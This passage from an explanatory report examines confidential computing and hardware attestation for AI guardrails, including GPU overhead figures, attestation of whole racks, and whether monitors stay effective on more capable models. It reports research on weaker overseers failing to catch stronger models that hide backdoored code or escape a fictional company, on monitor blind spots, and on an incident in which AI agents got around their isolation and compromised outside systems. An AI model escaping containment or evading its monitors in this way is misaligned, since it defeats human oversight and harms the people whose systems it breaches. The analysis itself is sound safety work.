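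Software can also reduce the number of commands by recording a whole round as one package, which the processor then starts with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per round, confidential mode made each round 2.4 times as long without this packaging and 1.04 times as long with it. Real programs often package only part of the round, as vLLM did in the test with Qwen3.5-9B.

A second software problem persists when the server gets busier. Normally, the GPU starts the next round while the CPU is still collecting the previous token. Confidential mode made the GPU wait for that token to finish copying. With SGLang, another popular program for running models, Qwen3-8B lost 34 percent of its throughput with 16 simultaneous requests and 39 percent with 64.

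Asad and Grunseid changed the software so that the copying happens in the background. With this patch, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1 percent in the main test and 6.5 percent in the worst case, with long inputs and outputs. The before and after figures are for different models, so model size could explain part of the improvement. But the researchers also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from software that nobody had adapted to confidential mode. The same may be true of some of the losses on the H100.

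### Encrypting the links between GPUs

Running a model across several GPUs adds further overhead. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic themselves, so the protection covers a group of GPUs and the links between them.

Encryption slows these links. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, direct copies between GPUs slowed by 11 to 18 percent. The rate at which four GPUs combined their results fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of about 16 percent, although the paper's table gives it as 10 percent. A very small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. This delay is especially a problem for expert parallelism, which sends many small messages.

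How much of the slowdown users notice depends on how long the GPUs wait for each other. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and the GPUs exchange a lot of data. When it writes the answer, they exchange much less at each step, mostly while they are already waiting for their own memory. A long answer therefore spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more tokens.

In tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, eight GPUs handled 32 requests at once with 1,024-token prompts. The overhead of confidential computing was 14.4 percent for 256-token answers and about 3 percent for 2,048-token answers. On four GPUs, the overhead for the longer answers was 1.5 percent, and the model still ran at 94 percent of its eight-GPU speed. Using more GPUs than a model needs therefore increases the overhead for little gain in speed.

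The loss also depends on how the provider splits the model. In one set of tests, MiniMax-M2.7 used tensor parallelism for part of each layer, and its loss grew from 9.0 percent with inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent with 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B ran without tensor parallelism, and its loss fell from 11.1 percent to 1.9 percent over the same range. The two runs used different models and numbers of GPUs, so they do not isolate the effect exactly, but the opposite trends fit the explanation.

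NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the performance of unprotected systems, but adds that actual results depend on the workload and configuration.

| Model | Hardware | Load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various | H100 | Most typical queries | Under 7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 new requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 new requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
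| Qwen3.5-9B, standard vLLM | 1 B200 | 8 requests at once | 33% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once | 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched, long answers | 4 B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched, long answers | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
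| MiniMax-M2.7, patched, short answers | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Not stated | NVIDIA GPUs | Not stated | 2% at best | NVIDIA, vendor's claim |

The overhead for a well-configured chat service is only a few percent, far below that of cryptographic proofs. A guardrail has a less favourable workload because it reads a whole conversation and then writes only a short verdict, a pattern that reduced performance by 14.4 percent on eight GPUs. Most guardrail models are small enough for one GPU and so avoid the overhead of encrypted links, but a provider that used a very large model to review conversations would incur it.

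These measurements also don't cover the largest models. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model Asad and Grunseid tested, has about a fifth as many parameters as the model in the example.

### A rack as one trusted system

NVIDIA sells Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, connected by NVLink so that they can work as one large accelerator. According to NVIDIA, these racks support many of today's largest AI deployments. But their main processor, Grace, does not support confidential computing, so a provider cannot put the model's server software in a TEE on that processor the way Asad and Grunseid did with Intel's chips. The most powerful Blackwell machines therefore have weaker protection than smaller Blackwell servers.

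NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to close this gap. Its new processor, Vera, supports confidential computing. NVIDIA describes a single security domain that covers 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. VentureBeat calls it the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. The GPUs have a combined memory of

72 × 288 GB = 20,736 GB, or about 21 TB

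The weights of the model in the example would take up a twentieth of this. If the system works as described, one rack could run any current frontier model with ample working memory and keep its intermediate results inside the protected area.

NVIDIA announced the system in January 2026. Its product page presents the confidential mode as available but does not state whether customers have received the racks, and nobody outside the company seems to have published measurements of that mode. The "up to 98%" figure is for NVIDIA's confidential computing in general, and NVIDIA gives no numbers for its claim of "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack.

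The verifier also has to establish that all these parts belong together. A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors has 108 devices to attest, plus the switches that connect them. In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA described the need to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. The open problems they listed included inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

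They also warned of substitution and relay attacks. Suppose 71 of a rack's 72 GPUs are genuine members, but the report for the last one comes from a GPU in another building. All 72 signatures are valid, but the device in the last GPU's place, which receives a share of the user's data, is outside the protected system. TEE.fail used the same technique with a single GPU. To prevent this, each device has to prove both what it is and which other devices it is connected to.

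Large numbers make ordinary maintenance harder too. Suppose that each of the 108 devices has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running outdated firmware on a given day. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. A verifier that insists on a perfect rack would refuse service every tenth day, while one that tolerates exceptions has to decide which of them are safe. When a technician replaces a broken GPU, the set of devices also changes, and the verifier needs a way to tell the repair from an attack. A user's phone is unlikely to make these judgements itself. It would probably have to rely on measured software in the rack, or on a separate verification service, to check every device and return one result.

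### Who wants the protection

Much of the demand for these systems comes from companies that want to protect their weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, but does not place it among the six most cost-effective. Several of the researchers work at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which designed the confidential inference system with Anthropic.

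Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to protect a model's weights when it runs on a customer's premises. NVIDIA also sells a "bare-metal" option, without virtual machines, in which an AI company controls the whole machine and the owner of the building or cloud is outside the trusted boundary. The AI company itself verifies the system. This arrangement protects the weights from the owner of the building or cloud, but by itself it gives users and regulators no evidence about the system.

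### Beyond one rack

Links between servers are harder to protect than NVLink. In an ordinary data centre, a network card can copy data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this direct copying on the systems they tested. The data must instead travel from the GPU to its processor, across the network to the second processor, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a GPU and its processor is encrypted and runs at about 10 GB per second, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU.

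The detour would affect many large services. To save time, providers often use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers. The first group has to send its intermediate results to the second. If a very long prompt produced a hypothetical 20 GB of these results, moving them from one GPU at 10 GB per second would take two seconds before the answer could start. Asad and Grunseid did not measure such services.

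A new standard called TDISP should eventually remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards join the TEE directly. It needs support from the processor, the GPU, the network card and their software, and Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet have it. Nertney and Gilson mention that NVIDIA has its own method for confidential computing across several machines, but the summary of their talk includes no performance figures.

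A rack as large as the NVL72 makes this problem less urgent for inference, because a provider can serve each copy of the model from a single rack. It doesn't solve the problem for training, which can keep thousands of GPUs exchanging results for months. The overhead of confidential training matters for safeguards too, because training inside TEEs could help stop a company from keeping an unencrypted copy of its own model.

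Asad and Grunseid measured that cost only within one server of eight GPUs:

| Training run | Normal time per step | Confidential time per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, with experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper puts the overhead at 10 to 13 percent, excluding the run with 8-bit numbers. At 13 percent, a 100-day training run would take 113 days or need correspondingly more hardware. The paper attributes the whole increase to encrypted communication between GPUs. Training across many servers would also require communication over the slower network, so the overhead could be considerably higher.

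Engineers would also lose detailed timing and profiling of the GPU, which confidential mode disables because an attacker could use these measurements to infer protected data. To find out why a training run has slowed down, they would have to rely on measurements from the CPU. This is an example of the debugging difficulty that Google DeepMind expected from training inside TEEs.

### Other companies' chips

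Most published measurements are of NVIDIA's GPUs, but several large AI companies also use other accelerators. A provider that moves requests between different kinds of chips can offer attestation only for requests that run on chips that support it. If 60 percent of its requests ran on confidential GPUs and the rest on chips without a confidential mode, attestation could cover at most 60 percent of requests.

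Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services in production, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes. Google launched Private AI Compute on its own TPU accelerators. Apple built Private Cloud Compute around its own chips, and NVIDIA reports that Apple will expand it with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes a more open alternative that serves language models on TEEs anyone can buy.

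AMD's rack for large models, Helios, has 31 TB of GPU memory, more than the NVL72. VentureBeat writes that NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD concentrates on open standards for connecting chips. That comparison doesn't show whether Helios can protect the GPUs and the links between them in addition to the main processor.

The same requirements apply to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and any accelerator that an AI company designs itself. Each needs its own signing key, protected memory, encrypted links and a format for evidence that outsiders can check. The verifier also has to trust each additional chipmaker. An AI company that designs its own accelerator would be vouching for the hardware that monitors it, unless someone else controlled the keys.

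OpenAI is now one of these companies. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, which it published in August 2026, focuses on the speed and power use of a chip it designed to run models. If OpenAI moves much of its service to Jalapeño, attested safeguards will cover that part of the service only if the chip can also produce attestation evidence.

### OpenAI's trial of Private Inference

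In May 2026 Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has since introduced a confidential inference product, Private Inference, at its developer conference on 29 September, and chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of business customers was testing it. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware, whose security customers can verify independently. OpenAI labels the product "Alpha", an early test version, and has set no date for general release.

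The public descriptions refer to frontier models without naming any. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers or the price. OpenAI also does not appear to have named the chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models run on a few GPUs in one server or across a whole rack. Without the design, they cannot compare the system's speed with the published measurements.

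Capacity seems to be limited. Shekar, the OpenAI employee who leads the project, said the company was acquiring confidential computing capacity so that it could expand. This suggests that OpenAI cannot switch on confidential mode across all its existing machines, although Shekar did not explain why. One possible reason is that some of those machines are in racks with Grace processors.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) presents OpenAI's private inference feature as part of a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems in which the provider cannot see it. OpenAI has promised verifiable controls but has not yet made clear how much of the evidence and code customers or outside reviewers will be able to check.

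OpenAI sells Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing but has not explained how the two connect. If OpenAI cannot read an exchange, both the classifier that selects exchanges for review and the software that later reviews them have to run inside the TEE or another protected system. Otherwise, a prompt that stayed hidden while the model answered it could become readable during the safety check.

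## Whether a verified safeguard still works on very capable models

Suppose a provider runs its largest model and a guardrail in one rack, nobody can tamper with the machines or forge their attestation reports, and every customer can verify both programs. If the provider replaces the model with a much stronger one, attestation remains as reliable as before, but the guardrail may become less reliable because it has to judge more difficult work.

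### Judging work the guardrail may not understand

A customer might ask for code to exploit a browser flaw that nobody has found before. A guardrail trained on known attacks has no example of this one, and if it is a much smaller model, it may not be able to work out what the code does. The attestation is the same whether or not the guardrail recognises the attack. This was true of Jin and colleagues' guardrail, which missed 46 percent of unsafe messages.

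A provider might also keep an existing guardrail when it introduces a stronger model. The guardrail's hash would still be on the approved list, although nobody had measured how often the guardrail catches the new model's harmful answers. A regulator could prevent this by approving each guardrail only for particular models.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models with the formula used in chess:

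chance that the weaker player wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points lower therefore wins about one game in 11. The researchers fitted curves to the games and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates allow for chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
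|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimate for hidden code looks more pessimistic than the results of the games the models actually played. Even the strongest models got malicious code past the weakest overseers only about half the time. More capable models won more often because more of their code worked, not because they disguised it better. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

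Debate did best, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is similarly encouraging. But a guardrail normally reads a single answer, without an opposing argument that it is harmful. A provider could run a second model in the TEE to make that argument, at extra cost.

Using a more capable model as the guardrail doesn't always solve the problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. On average, they fell 39 percentage points short of the best possible score. The study detected no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, though a sample of nine would reveal only a large effect. The same models scored at least 99.7 percent when told what to compare.

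Capability did matter in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), where models checked agents' research and coding against detailed criteria. Weaker judges were very sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and even advanced ones made many errors. The tasks probably explain the difference. Clear instructions may be enough when a guardrail only has to compare two things, but it also has to understand the code when it judges an exploit for an unknown flaw.

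The provider could use its strongest model as the guardrail, but the guardrail might then share blind spots with the model it monitors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors flagged harmful requests more often when the model would have refused them anyway, so they helped least with the requests it would not have refused. Adding more monitors did not solve this, as 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, and all seven together did worse than the best one alone under the same limit on false alarms. The products on sale may be no better, since specialised monitoring systems underperformed in the tests reported in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*.

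*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes building the classifier into the model itself instead of using a separate, weaker one. In this proposal, which is still theoretical, small modules would sort outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and the service would release them only to users with suitable credentials. In an attested service, the hash of the weights would then cover the classifier too. Reviewers would have to test the classifier, because they couldn't check it by reading it as they can with ordinary code.

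Testing also gets harder, because measuring a guardrail's accuracy requires knowing the right verdicts. *Pramana* (2026) argues that obtaining them can require a stronger judge, whose own accuracy is just as hard to establish. This is less of a problem in cybersecurity, where testers can run an exploit in a laboratory to see if it works, than in biology, where nobody should try out a protocol just to label a test question.

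More capable models can also be better at refusing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, so OpenAI adds classifiers and other monitoring.

### Agents that act outside the TEE

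A guardrail on a chat service can read everything the customer receives, but an agent does much of its work through tools that other companies run. Suppose a company asks an agent running inside a TEE to tidy its customer records. The agent reads the records from one service, runs a script on another and sends a file through a third. The guardrail can read the instructions the agent sends to these tools and the replies it gets back, but it can't observe what the tools do in between.

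Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. *MCPShield* (2026) points out that a tool runs on its provider's side and that the protocol returns only the result unless somebody adds separate auditing. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the agent's software also accepts a tool server's list of tools without verifying it, and has little evidence of the server's identity beyond its TLS certificate. *Governed MCP* (2026) adds that the specification does not require a safety check before an agent uses a tool.

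The shared standard does make such checks easier to add, because every tool call takes the same form. A single gateway in the TEE could inspect them all, much as the relay in Jin and colleagues' prototype does. *Governed MCP* would put the check in the operating system, because an agent that controlled its own host program could skip a check inside that program. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes admitting only servers with a signed clearance, and then allowing only a fixed list of their tools. Despite the word "Attested" in the title, this clearance is not hardware evidence of what the server runs.

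To extend hardware evidence to the whole task, every tool would need its own attested TEE. If a task used ten services and each had a 90 percent chance of offering attestation, the chance that all ten did would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35 percent. Longer tasks with more tools would do worse.

A guardrail may miss harm even with a complete record of tool calls. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that individually authorised actions can be harmful in combination. An agent tidying customer records may be allowed to read them and to send email, but not to email them to a stranger. A malicious document can also corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. To detect this, or misuse spread over many sessions, the guardrail needs a long history.

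Chu classified 116 papers by the part of the agent involved and how quickly the attack unfolds. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, though researchers had documented attacks in three of them. Chu did the classification alone and left out defences that companies use but have not published. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' agenda also thought this area needed work, ranking permission frameworks for agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing.

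OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external service, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Such monitoring may become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

### Flaws in the trusted software

Capable models also threaten the software inside the TEE. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

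An attacker with full control of the operating system could disable a guardrail in a confidential virtual machine after start-up, and the server in the toy example would still report 706. Attackers can also study the code in advance, because the provider has to show it to reviewers and often publishes it.

The model itself could be the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls isolating them during a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A TEE protects the programs inside it from outsiders but not from each other. This is a reason to give the guardrail its own TEE, as long as the model's answers can reach users only through the guardrail.

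Defenders can use the same abilities. A provider can have its strongest model search the trusted software for flaws before release, while outsiders get only a restricted version of the model. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access for defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", an advantage that may be temporary.

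How much this helps depends on the size of the trusted software. Suppose a large system contains 20 exploitable flaws and a small one contains two. An attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding each flaw that remains. If the provider doesn't search, the attacker almost certainly finds at least one in the large system:

1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.999

If the provider first finds and fixes 90 percent of the flaws, each original flaw has a 3 percent chance of surviving and reaching the attacker. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is then

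Large system: 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

Small system: 1 − 0.97² ≈ 0.06

These figures are invented and treat the flaws as independent. They suggest that the provider's search helps a lot, but that a large system, such as a confidential virtual machine with a full operating system, can remain risky even after a very good search. A guardrail in its own small TEE would be easier to defend, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen in it.

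Every repair changes the measurement, so if models found serious flaws every week, reviewers would have to approve a new version every week. Overlaps between versions, in which the flawed one stays in service as it did at sol pbc, would also become more common.

### From demonstration to production

Gekker and colleagues call the gap between confidential computing demonstrations and production systems "substantial". Companies have to manage keys at scale and fit attestation into the automated systems that build and release their software. They lack monitoring tools that work without exposing protected data, and they are unsure how to respond to an incident when engineers cannot see inside the TEE.

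The agenda also calls for common attestation standards across hardware makers, and for thorough benchmarks covering different chips, models and workloads. Asad and Grunseid's measurements supply some of these benchmarks. Most current work protects inference, which leaves training data, research code and intermediate versions of models exposed. AI companies and cloud providers are already working together on inference, OpenAI with Microsoft on Azure and Anthropic with Amazon on AWS.

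Incidents will likely become harder to investigate as models become more capable. If a guardrail misses an attack, or a model breaks into the software around it, the provider has to investigate inside a system built to keep the provider out. CORDE lets a second AI agent investigate and report back, but that agent may also fail to understand what a more capable model did.

Some of the agenda's authors disclose that their companies could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had influenced the paper.

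### A base layer or a shrinking benefit

One view is that confidential computing is a base layer whose value does not depend on the model's capability, because attestation identifies the guardrail equally well for weak and strong models. Attestation may even become more useful as models become more capable, because strong safeguards are expensive and get in customers' way. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, so a provider under commercial pressure would have a reason to weaken such checks quietly. Gekker and colleagues argue that attestation lets companies make believable commitments to security, which could encourage competitors to match them.

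The opposing view is that the proof matters less as the guardrail's own quality becomes the weak point. The arithmetic supports this, at least for catching misuse:

share caught = share of harmful requests the guardrail checks × share of those it recognises

Suppose a provider would secretly skip the guardrail for 20 percent of requests unless attestation prevented it.

| Harmful requests the guardrail recognises | Caught without attestation | Caught with attestation | Gain |
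|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 10% | 8% | 10% | 2 points |

The proof is equally sound in each row, but it prevents much less harm when the guardrail is poor. Keeping a patient's question secret from the provider, or a model's weights from a thief, doesn't depend on how good the guardrail is, but it does require the trusted software to be secure.

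Researchers could learn which view is closer to the truth by repeating the same measurements as models improve:

| Measurement | Result favouring the base-layer view | Result favouring the weak-point view |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a guardrail on successive models | It stays high with clear instructions and regular updates | It falls even when the provider updates the guardrail |
| Harmful agent tasks caught from inside the TEE | A gateway catches nearly as many as a monitor that can also see inside the tools | Most of the harm is visible only inside the tools |
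| New flaws that models find in the trusted software | Each search finds fewer, and repairs reach verifiers quickly | Each stronger model finds more serious flaws |

Investigations of real incidents would be the most direct evidence, because they could show how safeguards usually failed. Attestation could have exposed safeguards that were off or misconfigured, but it would have made no difference if they had run as intended and missed the attack. The Hugging Face incident fits the base-layer view better, because OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards during a test, and its later tests suggested that the production safeguards would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards deliberately, so attestation would have helped only if somebody had the authority to stop a test that lacked the production safeguards.
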